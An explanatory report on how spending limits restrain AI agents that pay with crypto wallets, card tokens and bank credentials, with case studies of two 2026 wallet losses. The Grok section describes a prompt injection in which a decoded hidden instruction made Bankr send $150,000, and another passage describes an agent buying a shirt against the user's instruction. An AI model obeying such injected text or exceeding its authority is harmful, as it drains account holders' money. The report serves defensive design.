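Fireblocks relies more on the wallet's balance to limit losses. Its x402 agent has no spending limit in its own code. By default, it checks only that its vault, the account holding its money, can cover the payment, and the vault pays whatever the seller asks. Fireblocks therefore advises companies to give each agent a separate vault with a small working budget. Companies can also add rules that cap each payment at $1 or less, cap hourly or daily spending, restrict recipients and require a person's approval above a threshold. Fireblocks applies these rules when it signs a payment, so they hold even if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent.

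Coinbase's products expose different amounts of money. In its standalone x402 wallet, only the user can set the maximum per payment and per session, add funds, or send money to an arbitrary address. Its command-line wallet also lets the agent send money and trade, and Coinbase enforces the limits before each transaction. With Coinbase for Agents, the agent pays from the user's ordinary USDC balance, so the user doesn't have to create or fund a separate wallet. But if the user keeps $20,000 there, the balance does little to limit losses, and the user has to rely on the spending limits.

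Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a payment service to companies that build agents. Each payment belongs to a session with an expiry time and, if the developer sets one, a maximum spend. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* explains that the service checks the session's budget before signing a payment, in ordinary code outside the language model. The user puts money into a Coinbase or Stripe Privy wallet and authorizes the agent to spend it, but the developer creates the session, so the user may not be the one who chooses the limit.

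An account holder can also put the limit in a smart contract. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) describes accounts that give the agent a session key restricted by conditions such as a cap of 100 USDC a day, a list of allowed recipients and an expiry date. The contract checks the conditions itself, and the owner can revoke the key without moving the money. But a bug in the contract can defeat the limit. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the security firm Quantstamp audited one such account and found that session keys with spending limits could drain it. Another bug gave every session key the same permissions.

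All these limits should hold if an attacker controls only the agent, unless the code has a bug or the agent can access the controls. An attacker who can change the limits is a greater danger.

| Limit | Who can raise it | What an attacker with that power could do |
|---|---|---|
| Circle's policy | Someone with access to the wallet and the emailed confirmation code | Raise the caps and spend the balance |
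| Fireblocks' policy | Policy administrators, ideally two together | Remove the rules, leaving the vault's balance as the limit |
| Coinbase's wallet limits | The user, in the wallet's own interface | Raise both limits, spend the balance and possibly add funds |
| AWS's session budget | Anyone whose role can create sessions | Open larger sessions, and spend the wallet's balance if the role can also make payments |
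| A smart contract's cap | Usually the holder of the owner's key | Change the cap or take everything in the account |

AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* tells developers to separate permission to create sessions from permission to make payments. A program with both could get around any limit by opening another session with a bigger budget. Circle's separation is weaker, because the agent operates the wallet through the same command-line program that changes the wallet's limits, and the emailed code is the main barrier to the agent changing them.

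### Why a small balance still binds

The USDC contract rejects any transfer larger than the paying wallet's balance, so the balance limits an agent's losses even if the policy software fails to run, misreads the amount or has the wrong limit on file. If a Fireblocks administrator types a daily cap of $5,000 instead of $50, an agent with $50 in its vault can still lose only $50.

The agent might sign authorizations for more money than its wallet holds. If it signs $70 of payments from a $50 wallet, at least $20 of them will fail at settlement. The sellers bear that loss if they have already done the work, though they can withhold the results.

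Each refill raises the most the agent can lose, so a wallet that refills whenever it runs low has no fixed maximum loss. An address with an unused allowance can also withdraw money added later, even after the account holder has shut down the agent. The account holder therefore has to revoke the allowance as well as stop the agent before adding more money.

### Five cents at a time

Coinbase gives $0.05 per payment and $5 per session as examples of limits. Suppose an agent with those limits and $50 in its wallet gets stuck and starts buying the same five-cent report once a second. Every payment passes the per-payment limit, but after 100 payments the agent has spent its $5 session budget, and the wallet rejects the next one.

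Other rules would give very different losses by 8 a.m.:

| Rules in addition to the $0.05 limit | Payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5 session limit, one session | 100 | $5 |
| $5 session limit, with a new session whenever one runs out | 1,000 | $50 |
| No session limit | 1,000 | $50 |
| No session limit, with a $50 refill whenever the wallet is empty | 28,800 | $1,440 |

New sessions can open without anyone approving more spending. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes an option that automatically creates or reuses a session with a default spending limit. An agent that runs repeatedly with that option could get a new budget each time a session ends, and the wallet's balance would then be what limits its total spending.

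Base's *x402 payments* describes a payment tool for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The caller sets a maximum with each request. If the agent sets that maximum itself, an attacker who controls the agent can raise it.

### AESP: eight checks before signing

The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP) is a research design that combines most of these limits. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, tests each request against the account holder's policy in a fixed order:

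1. The amount is within the per-payment limit.
2. The time is within permitted hours.
3. The recipient is on the approved list.
4. The blockchain is on the approved list.
5. The type of transaction is on the approved list.
6. The agent has already made a successful payment under this policy, if the account holder wants to review the first one.
7. The payment leaves the required minimum balance.
8. The payment fits within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

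A request that passes every check goes on to signing, while one that fails any check goes to the account holder, who has 30 minutes by default to approve it. The eighth check also reserves the money so that simultaneous requests can't overspend the budget. Signed payments continue to count against the budget.

AESP's budgets can allow more spending than they appear to. An agent may have several policies, and a request has to satisfy only one of them, so an agent with a $500 policy can still spend $500 after a $100 daily policy is added. Circle instead applies the stricter of two overlapping limits. AESP also keeps a separate budget for each token on each blockchain, so a $500 daily limit on USDC on each of three blockchains allows $1,500 a day.

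Raising a budget requires the account holder's fingerprint or face. If an attacker takes over the account holder's phone, AESP offers no protection. The guarantee also fails if the agent can reach the signing software without going through the checks, so Wang puts the software and the checks in an isolated process that accepts only payment requests.

Wang has built the software and run 208 tests on its parts, but hasn't yet reported how well it stops attacks. The planned experiment will use 1,000 unauthorized requests and 500 legitimate ones, all synthetic. Wang predicts that AESP will automatically block at least 90 percent of the unauthorized requests, block or send for review at most 5 percent of the legitimate ones, and typically add less than 200 milliseconds to each transaction. The prediction about blocking seems inconsistent with the published algorithm, which can approve a request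 or send it to a person but can't block one by itself.

### What a tight cap costs

A lower cap protects more money but interrupts more tasks. The budget check in *APEX* saved $150 but let only 52.8 percent of requests succeed. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the value of the refused requests, which the spending figures don't measure.

A cap well above normal spending can leave nearly all tasks uninterrupted. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) capped an experimental agent's model fees at $3 to $10 per task, depending on the benchmark, and no task reached its cap. On 80 tasks with a $5 cap, the most expensive run cost $2.66. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, attempted the same 80 tasks without a cap, and its most expensive run cost $12.66. A $5 cap would have stopped it on only one or two of the tasks, depending on the model's effort setting. Purchases may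 vary more than model fees, but an account holder can still record what ordinary tasks cost and set the cap somewhat higher.

Agents can also work within a budget. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, they succeeded in 304 of 324 runs on the budget tasks. Good budgeting isn't a reason to raise the cap, though, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only 26.9 percent of the adversarial ones.

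Restricting recipients may interrupt less work than restricting amounts. With Uchibeke's outside check, the model asked to make a payment in 25,527 runs, and at least one payment went through in 25,370 of them. The check refused forbidden recipients without stopping payments to permitted ones. Loosening the rules to avoid interruptions can remove most of the protection. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) tested the same kind of check against people trying to talk an agent into a transfer. They succeeded in 74.6 percent of attempts when the policy allowed any merchant and high amounts, and in none under a strict policy. But an agent that has to find new sellers can't work from a short list of approved recipients, so its account holder has to rely more on amount limits.

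Sending refused payments to a person avoids some interruptions but takes that person's time and attention. Wang warns that someone who gets 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without reading them. An attacker could send that many on purpose, and AESP doesn't yet limit how often requests can be sent. Wang hasn't measured this effect, but the risk is a reason for account holders not to set the cap so low that routine purchases need approval.

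Idle money in the wallets costs much less. A company with 100 agents and $50 in each wallet has $5,000 tied up, and at 4 percent interest it gives up $200 a year. If each agent usually spends $10 a day, the company could cut the balances to $10 and top them up daily. That would save $160 a year and reduce the most it could lose between top-ups from $5,000 to $1,000. However, an agent that needed $12 one day would have to wait for more money.

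## Two agent wallets emptied in 2026

A wallet's balance is a dependable limit on losses only if the account holder controls what goes into it, and on a blockchain anyone can send tokens to anyone. In February and May 2026, two agents gave away tokens, each losing well over $100,000 at market value. In both cases, most or all of the money in the wallet had come from somewhere other than the account holder.

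### Lobstar Wilde's gift

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. He gave it about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, along with trading tools and an account on X. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash told the agent to turn the money into $1 million and make no mistakes, which is a very soft limit. In his own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash says he gave it a looser brief, which was to have fun and do whatever it wanted with the money.

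Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the agent's wallet 5 percent of the supply and arranged for it to collect trading fees. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged on X, usually with a mocking comment.

On February 22, a user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $310, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR for the user, then sent him all the LOBSTAR it had, 52,439,283 tokens. He sold them within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000.

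### A misread decimal or a lost record

One explanation for the size of the transfer is a misplaced decimal point. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) traces the idea to an X user who suspected that the agent had misread the token's decimal places or a number's format.

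Pash blames a crash in the agent's previous session, which failed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. He had to start a new session, which wiped the conversation. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before condensing a long conversation, but a crash skips that step. Pash told the agent to read its old messages. From them it learned that it gave tokens away, but not that it already owned about 52 million of them. When it checked its balance after buying $300 of LOBSTAR, it treated the whole balance as the tokens it had just bought.

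The transfer matched the agent's entire holding, which makes an error in calculating the gift less likely, since multiplying the right number by 1,000 would have produced that total only by coincidence. It is more plausible that the agent misread its balance. At the prices in the news reports, 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $442, close to what the agent had just spent, so a balance misread as 52,439 would have looked about right. The agent could have both misread its balance and lost its record of the earlier tokens.

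Anyone can check the transfer on the blockchain, but Pash is the only source for the crash and for what the agent read. He also benefited from the publicity, which increased trading and the fees that went to the agent's wallet. By his account, the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day. SolanaFloor notes that some traders wondered whether the episode was a stunt.

Pash recommends checking the balance before and after a transaction, which would probably have caught this error. A payment limit would have caught it whatever the cause.

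### What 52 million tokens were worth

A limit on the payment would have had to be set in some unit, and reports differ on the value of what the agent gave away. HodlFM puts the market value at $441,788, but quotes a post in which the agent put it at a quarter of a million dollars.

| What the figure measures | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Market value at the transfer | About $450,000 | Pash |
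| Market value at the transfer | $440,000 to $442,000 | HodlFM, SolanaFloor, Chloe |
| Market value at the transfer | About $250,000 | Sikder, the agent's post |
| What the recipient got | About $40,000 | SolanaFloor, Sikder, Chloe |
| Market value after the price recovered | Almost $550,000 | SolanaFloor |

Market value is the latest price of one token times the number of tokens. The price of LOBSTAR was moving fast, so the two lower figures for market value may come from different moments. A quick sale would bring in less than either figure, because few people wanted to buy LOBSTAR and each sale pushed the price down. The recipient's sale brought in about 9% of the $442,000.

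How much Pash lost depends on what he would otherwise have done with the tokens. If he had sold them all at once, he would have got about $40,000. If he had sold them gradually after the price recovered, he might have got several times that. A cap has to be set before anyone knows which he would have done, so the account holder has to choose its unit in advance, and each choice has a weakness.

A cap on the number of tokens can be enforced without knowing their price, but its dollar value changes as the price does. HodlFM reported that the market value of all LOBSTAR fell to around $600,000 during the sale, and SolanaFloor reported that it reached about $13 million within a day. A limit of 100,000 tokens per payment would have been worth about $57 at the lower market value and $1,240 at the higher.

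A cap on market value adjusts to the token's price, but it lets the agent give away more tokens when the price crashes. When the total LOBSTAR supply was worth $600,000, the agent's 5 percent would have counted as $30,000, so a $50,000 limit would have let it give away its entire holding. The price then rebounded, and the same tokens were again worth over $400,000.

A cap on sale value comes closest to the cash the account holder could have raised that afternoon. For a thinly traded token it is also the most permissive of the three in dollar terms, because it gives the lowest estimate:

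| Per-payment limit | Valued at $442,000 | Valued at $250,000 | Valued at $40,000 (sale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| $50,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| $300,000 | Refuse | Allow | Allow |

A $500 limit would have allowed the $310 gift and stopped the accident, whichever unit the software used. A $50,000 limit, equal to all the money Pash had put in, would have failed if the software used the sale value. The safest arrangement for a token like this is a dollar limit and a token limit together. The $310 gift came to between 37,000 and 65,000 tokens, so it would have passed both a $500 limit and a 100,000-token limit. The token limit would still have capped a transfer at 100,000 tokens if the price had crashed.

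A cap's unit also determines which payments count toward it. Circle's transfer caps, which cover only its own two stablecoins, would not have counted the LOBSTAR. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a wallet that instead adds up the estimated dollar value of everything that leaves it over 24 hours, including swaps. If an agent swaps $10 of USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another stablecoin, that counts as $20, although the account holder has lost almost nothing. One of Lobstar Wilde's ordinary gifts would have counted as about $600, half for buying the tokens and half for sending them. A $500 daily limit calculated this way would have interrupted every gift of that size.

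Pash describes no such limit in his retrospective. He had written that developers should shape an agent's personality and motivations and avoid telling it what not to do. Without a set limit, the most the agent could lose was its wallet's full balance, which the strangers' gift had raised from $50,000 to nearly $500,000 at market prices.

### The wallet tied to Grok's account

Bankr carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions on X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. Gerrard (2026) describes the wallet as unofficial in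 *Grok AI unofficial crypto wallet hacked with an NFT*.

The money in Grok's wallet came from trading fees on a token that Grok had named. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) recounts how a user asked Grok for a name in March 2025 and launched DebtReliefBot (DRB) through Bankr. Later the same day, another user got Grok to send them about 4 ether of the fees. Bankr responded by ignoring all posts from Grok, and the wallet then collected more than $600,000 in further fees.

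That protection was gone by May 2026. On May 4, an attacker got Grok to decode a disguised message containing a payment instruction. Grok posted the decoded text as a public reply addressed to Bankr's bot, and Bankr sent 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to the attacker. BeInCrypto values the tokens at $150,000 to $174,000, while CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts them at $155,000 to $200,000.

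Prompt injection usually makes an agent misuse its own tools. Here, Grok only had to answer a question in public, as it routinely does. Bankr treated the post as an instruction because it came from the account that controlled the wallet. Checking the account couldn't reveal that a stranger had supplied the words. The attacker didn't need a private key or a password.

Bankr says it doesn't hold the wallet's keys, but its software controlled which posts counted as instructions and sent the transaction, so who held the keys would have made little difference to the outcome. Its founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, says the block on Grok's posts disappeared when the team rewrote the agent. Bankr is the only source for that explanation, although Peaster's 2025 article confirms that the block once existed.

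An outsider also seems to have enabled transfers from the wallet. Bankr's full transfer tools came with a club membership, and a membership NFT, a one-of-a-kind token, was enough to activate them. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the NFT to Grok's wallet, Gerrard says a different user sent it the day before, and CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker found it there. Bankr's help page has since described the original club NFTs as collectibles that "do not grant membership."

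The attacker quickly sold the DRB. Bankr says the attacker returned 80 percent of the funds, which leaves about $30,000 to $35,000 missing, based on BeInCrypto's valuations. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force calls this theft, and says the attacker offered to return the 80 percent only after members of the token's community had obtained his personal details. An attacker who had hidden his identity better might have kept everything.

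Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Either would have blocked the transfer, so evidently neither applied to Grok's wallet on May 4. Under the daily limit, the attacker would have needed 300 days to take $150,000. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped even the first $500, but Bankr leaves that control off by default. Nobody was looking after Grok's wallet, so its protection depended on the defaults.

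Bankr's dollar limits raise the same question of units as LOBSTAR did. Bankr prices each transaction from exchange quotes when it is submitted, and refuses it if no price is available. This is the right default, because an agent could otherwise give away any amount of a token with no available price. The dollar value also depends on how many tokens the quote covers. Multiplying the price of one DRB by 3 billion gives the market value, but a quote for selling all 3 billion at once could be far lower, so a limit based on that quote would let more tokens through.

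### Who may change a limit

Gifts from outsiders weakened the limits on both wallets. The LOBSTAR allocation raised how much Pash's agent could lose, and the NFT apparently let Grok's wallet send money. An account holder can move unexpected tokens out of the agent's wallet or cap payments in every token it might receive. A wallet's permissions shouldn't depend on what it contains, because anyone who can send it a token could then change them.

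The agent shouldn't be able to change its limits either. On Bankr, changing the wallet's limits requires logging in to the website, which an agent can't do with the key it uses to send requests. By default, the wallet also can't pay a newly approved recipient for 24 hours, which gives the account holder some time to notice an address they didn't add. Binance lets an agent read its daily limit, but the account holder has to change it in the company's app. Both safeguards work only if the agent doesn't have access to the account holder's login.

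An agent may still be able to get its limit raised by asking. In MetaMask's system, a payment above the limit prompts the account holder to approve it with a second factor, such as a code, and to set a new limit. This is convenient if the old limit was too low, but the account holder has to decide while a payment is waiting, when the quickest way to clear it is to agree.

A stricter option is to make the limit impossible to edit. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider register a promise, such as a maximum payment, and record a hash of its terms on a blockchain. The provider can't quietly change the maximum, because different terms require a new promise. A payment above the maximum breaks the promise even if a prompt injection caused the payment. But the verifier examines the records after the user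 complains, so the design can compensate someone for a transfer like the one from Grok's wallet but can't prevent it.

Limits also need protection against mistakes by the people who maintain the software. According to 0xDeployer, Bankr started obeying Grok again because the rewrite accidentally left out the rule against it. An automated test that requested a payment as Grok and checked that Bankr refused could have caught the omission before release. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account and a setting that lets users disable payments triggered by replies on X. The new block doesn't protect a wallet tied to another chatbot that repeats what strangers ask it to, but a $500 limit would keep the loss down whichever chatbot posted the instruction.

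## Card and bank credentials with built-in limits

Nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain, so most of the money taken from Grok's wallet came back only because the attacker returned it. An account holder who gives an agent a card has more protection. The bank can refuse a payment that breaks a spending limit, and if a bad payment goes through anyway, laws and card network rules may limit the account holder's liability. A liability limit shifts most of the loss to a bank or merchant without reducing the total.

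### From authorization to settlement

A card payment takes place in two stages, which can be days apart.

1. The merchant sends the card details and the amount to its payment company, which passes them through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that provided the card.
2. The issuer checks that the card is active, that the amount fits within the card's limits and that nothing suggests fraud. It then approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds.
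3. If the issuer approves, it places a hold on that amount. No money has moved yet.
4. The merchant submits the final amount, often when it ships the goods. The issuer pays the merchant's bank through the network and charges the account holder.

The issuer applies the limit in step 2, but the account holder pays the amount in step 4, which can be higher. A restaurant adds a tip, a hotel adds minibar charges, and a grocer replaces an item with a more expensive one. A US fuel pump may authorize $1 to check that the card works and then charge for a full tank.

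Suppose an agent has a card with a $100 limit and orders $95 of food. The issuer approves $95, the restaurant adds a 20 percent tip, and the final charge is $114. The account holder has spent $14 more than the limit, although the issuer enforced it correctly. Some merchants can also submit a charge that the issuer never authorized, for example after their connection failed. The issuer may be able to send that charge back, but only after the merchant submits it. An account holder who can't afford to lose more than $100 therefore needs a card limit somewhat below $100.

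### Who can enforce the limit

Any of the companies that handle the payment can apply a limit, but each of them can check only the payments it sees.

| Company | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Every authorization on the card | Usually the goods, and payments by other means |
| Card network | Payments made with its own cards and tokens | Payments on other networks |
| Wallet or payment company | Payments it handles | Payments through anyone else |
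| Merchant | The goods, and the agent's orders in its own shop | Everything the agent buys elsewhere |

The issuer is best placed to enforce a cumulative budget. If the two $600 payments under one AP2 mandate had been on a single card with a $1,000 limit, the issuer would have seen both and declined the second. But an issuer sees little more than the merchant and the amount, so $95 of gift cards would look the same as $95 of groceries.

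PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company's agents need permission to spend money rather than money of their own, which lets the company keep its cash in one place. The company avoids having to top up many small wallets, but it loses the protection that a small balance provides if someone mistypes the limit.

### A token for one purchase

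OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for purchases inside chatbots. When a buyer approves an order in ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the card details to a payment company, which returns a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only under set conditions. The merchant then charges the token. ACP's *Delegate payment* requires OpenAI to specify the maximum charge, the currency, the merchant, the checkout session and an expiry time. It also requires a reason for the token, and the only one allowed is a one-time payment.

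A thief who stole the token for a $50 order couldn't use it at another shop, in another checkout or after it expired, and couldn't charge more than $50. Adyen, a payment company that supports the protocol, ties each token to the merchant's own account code. The protocol avoids AP2's confusion over dollars and cents by giving all amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so 5000 means $50 or ¥5,000, depending on the currency.

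The maximum applies to the charge itself. The payment company that issued the token also processes the charge, so it can refuse a final amount above the maximum, whereas a card issuer might check only the authorization.

But the protocol caps each token and not the number of tokens, so, like any per-payment limit, it does little to stop repeated payments. OpenAI can attach a unique key to a request so that resending the request doesn't create a second token. The key is optional, though, and an agent stuck in a loop that starts a new checkout each time will get a new token each time. In practice, human approval of every order prevents this.

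The maximum is also correct only if OpenAI sends the right figure. The account holder approves the purchase but, unlike with an AP2 mandate, doesn't sign the limit.

A single-use virtual card does a similar job and works at almost any merchant that takes cards. The issuer creates a card number for one purchase, with its own limit, and declines any later attempt to use it. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that the payments processor FIS recommended virtual cards for agents in October 2026, with spending limits, lists of approved merchants and automatic expiry. If a merchant ships an order in two parcels and charges for each one, the second charge to a single-use card fails.

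### Mastercard's credential chain

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives each agent its own token in place of the card number, so the issuer can tell the agent's purchases from the cardholder's and cancel the token without replacing the card. The token identifies the agent but doesn't record the cardholder's instructions. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to record them (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*).

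Verifiable Intent is a chain of signed credentials. A credential provider, such as the issuer, gives the cardholder a credential that confirms their identity. The cardholder signs a second credential, similar to an open AP2 mandate, that names the agent's key and limits what the agent may buy. The agent signs for the purchase, and anyone who checks the chain can see whether the purchase fits the cardholder's terms. Each company receives only the details it needs, so a merchant can confirm that it is on the approved list without seeing the rest of the list.

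Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* specification was still a draft, version 0.1. Its budget, like AP2's, depends on someone keeping a running total. Schrock (2026) argues in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token can't enforce a shared budget across several copies of a system or handle retries safely. Schrock's company is proposing its own standard to fix this, but the argument holds regardless. Mastercard or the issuer could keep the total for payments on one card, but if the budget also covered a Visa card and a stablecoin wallet, someone would have to track spending across all three.

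That problem is more pressing for payments between machines, which can be tiny and numerous. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard service built on x402, a standard that many stablecoin wallets use and that can also carry card payments. In Mastercard's demonstration, a snack business owner gives an agent $400 to run a social media campaign, and the agent pays for the advertising, images, music and script. The $400 covers all payments across many sellers. An agent paying 27 cents at a time, one of the prices Roberts mentions, could make 1,481 payments within that budget, so a per-payment limit would be almost useless. Roberts doesn't explain who counts the payments, which determines whether the $400 is a hard limit.

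Visa's Intelligent Commerce, announced in 2025, also gives agents tokens in place of card numbers and lets cardholders set spending limits and other conditions. Roberts presumes that Visa and American Express are building services like Mastercard's for machine payments.

### Money blocked in advance

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money directly between bank accounts, has a feature that comes closer to a prepaid balance. The customer approves a block on part of their account for a named merchant, and the merchant can then take several payments from the blocked amount without asking again. The money stays in the customer's account until the merchant takes it, but the customer can't spend it on anything else.

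Suppose a customer blocks ₹5,000 for a grocer and asks an agent to do the shopping. The agent places orders for ₹2,000 and ₹1,800, which leaves ₹1,200. If it then tries to spend ₹1,500, the bank refuses. As with a prepaid balance, the bank doesn't need a separate record of past spending. The merchant also can't add a tip or substitute an item if that would take the total above ₹5,000.

In October 2025, UPI's operator announced a trial that used blocked funds for purchases through ChatGPT. The method suits an agent that shops repeatedly at a few known merchants. An agent that compares twenty sellers would need either twenty blocks or a new approval after choosing a seller.

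### Walmart's limits for agents

Merchants can also set limits for shopping agents. In October 2026, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, which give each agent a separate profile in the customer's Walmart account. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that customers can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy within a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. In November, Meta's Muse became the first agent to use a profile, according to KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* (2026).

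Before Walmart made this change, an agent signed in as the customer, and the order history didn't show which of them had bought what. In *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, Rijo (2026) notes that the agent never receives the card number, and that Walmart's announcement didn't specify whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. With a $100 limit, an agent that tries to place one $100 order a day for 30 days would spend $3,000 if the limit is per order or per day, but $100 if it is monthly.

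A customer with two agents has two limits, which add together, and neither applies at any other shop. Amazon instead blocks outside shopping agents, including Muse.

These designs differ most in what they count and in how the account holder can stop them:

| Credential | What it caps | Who checks | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP token | One charge by one merchant | The payment company that issued the token | It expires, and Stripe's version can be revoked earlier |
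| Mastercard agent token with Verifiable Intent | Whatever the cardholder signed | The merchant, Mastercard or the issuer | Cancel the token |
| Visa agent token | Spending under the cardholder's conditions | Visa and the issuer | Cancel the token |
| Single-use virtual card | One authorization | The issuer | Close the card |
| UPI block | One merchant's total | The customer's bank | Cancel the block |
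| Walmart Agent Profile | Spending at Walmart | Walmart | Turn off or delete the profile |

Cancelling any of these stops future purchases but doesn't necessarily stop a payment that the issuer has already authorized.

### What the account holder bears after a loss

US law caps what a consumer can lose to unauthorized payments. The credit card cap is simple, but the debit card cap depends on how quickly the consumer reports the problem.

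| Payment | Most the consumer bears |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized, credit card | $50 |
| Unauthorized, lost or stolen debit card, reported within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
| The same, reported later but within 60 days of the bank statement | $500 |
| The same, reported later still | Up to $500, plus whatever the thief takes after the 60 days |
| Authorized, either card | The full amount |

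Visa and Mastercard usually waive even the $50 under their own zero-liability policies. Businesses have less protection because the debit card rules cover only consumer accounts, and an issuer can negotiate different credit card terms with a company that has cards for ten or more employees.

A consumer whose agent charges $3,000 to a credit card owes at most $50 if the payments were unauthorized and the full $3,000 if they were authorized. That classification affects the consumer's loss more than any setting on the card does, and the consumer can't settle it in advance.

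A chargeback is the card networks' procedure for taking a disputed payment back from the merchant. The cardholder complains to the issuer, which reverses the payment and gives a reason, such as fraud, a duplicate charge, or goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. The merchant can accept the reversal or send evidence against it, and if the issuer and the merchant's bank still disagree, the network decides.

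Some agent failures fit these chargeback reasons well. If a merchant's false claim led an agent to buy $195 shoes, the account holder may be able to dispute the charge on the grounds that the shoes were misdescribed, provided they can prove what the listing claimed. Repeated orders are harder to dispute. If an agent stuck in a loop orders the same lamp fifty times and fifty lamps arrive, the merchant has charged correctly for each one. A purchase that was only a poor choice gives no grounds for a chargeback.

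The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves the merchant and its payment company responsible for refunds and chargebacks. Cross reports that merchants also bear the loss by default when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, because the networks wrote their rules for human buyers. Merchants therefore have good reason to want proof of what the customer authorized.

### The shirt nobody asked the agent to buy

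Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives an example that tests these rules. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

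A $30 spending limit wouldn't have prevented the purchase, because the shirt cost less than that. The limit for this task should have been zero. ACP comes close to that by default, because the agent has no token until the buyer approves an order. But if the user saved a card with the retailer and gave the agent access to the account weeks earlier, the agent can still check out, because the retailer can't see today's instruction.

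If an agent buys a shirt with a saved credit card after the user told it not to, the purchase may not count as unauthorized. US law defines unauthorized use of a credit card as use by a person other than the cardholder who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The agent had no actual authority, because the user told it not to buy. But it may have had apparent authority, which exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it look as though someone has permission. Giving the agent access to an account with a saved card could count as such conduct. A bank might also argue that the agent is a tool rather than a person, so the cardholder made the purchase, much as if they had clicked the wrong button. A cardholder who keeps the shirt has also benefited from the purchase.

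The debit card rules are less favourable to the user. Under the official commentary on them, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The commentary was written with family members and co-workers in mind, but banks can apply the same reasoning to agents. The question is unsettled. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) gives one side's view, from a person in the banking industry who argues that a transaction can't count as unauthorized if the customer shared their login details.

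Prompt injection makes it harder to distinguish authorized payments from unauthorized ones. If a malicious web page causes an agent to reveal a card number and a thief uses it, the case is ordinary fraud because the thief had no authority to make the payment. If the page instead causes the agent to pay the thief directly, the account holder may have a much weaker claim to recover the same loss, because the payment came from an agent they chose to trust.

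Fourez expects Verifiable Intent to help resolve disputes quickly and fairly by giving everyone the same record. The record won't always favour the account holder. If the user had signed no permission that covered the shirt, the lack of one would support their claim. But if they had signed a permission last week for clothes up to $30, the record would show that the purchase was within its terms, even though today they asked the agent only to look.

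To avoid this, Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn each request into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the limits would be 15 minutes of searching, no purchases and no passing of spending power to another agent. The user would approve them before the agent started, the provider would sign them, and the other companies would check them before each action. The retailer would then have refused the order. The proposal would work only if retailers agreed to check the limits, and it would add a step to every errand.

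For now, the easiest remedy is to return the shirt. Even if the purchase was unauthorized, federal law would let a credit card issuer hold the user liable for the full price, because the shirt cost less than $50.

### Banks that keep agents out

Several large US banks have decided not to let outside agents operate in customers' accounts (Abdullahi, 2026, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*). JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank wouldn't admit "just any outside agent" because the risk to clients and the bank was too high (Dunya News). Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said that Schwab also blocks unauthorized agents, though it hasn't often had to. Morgan Stanley has blocked them too, according to a person familiar with the matter, but hasn't seen any rogue agents.

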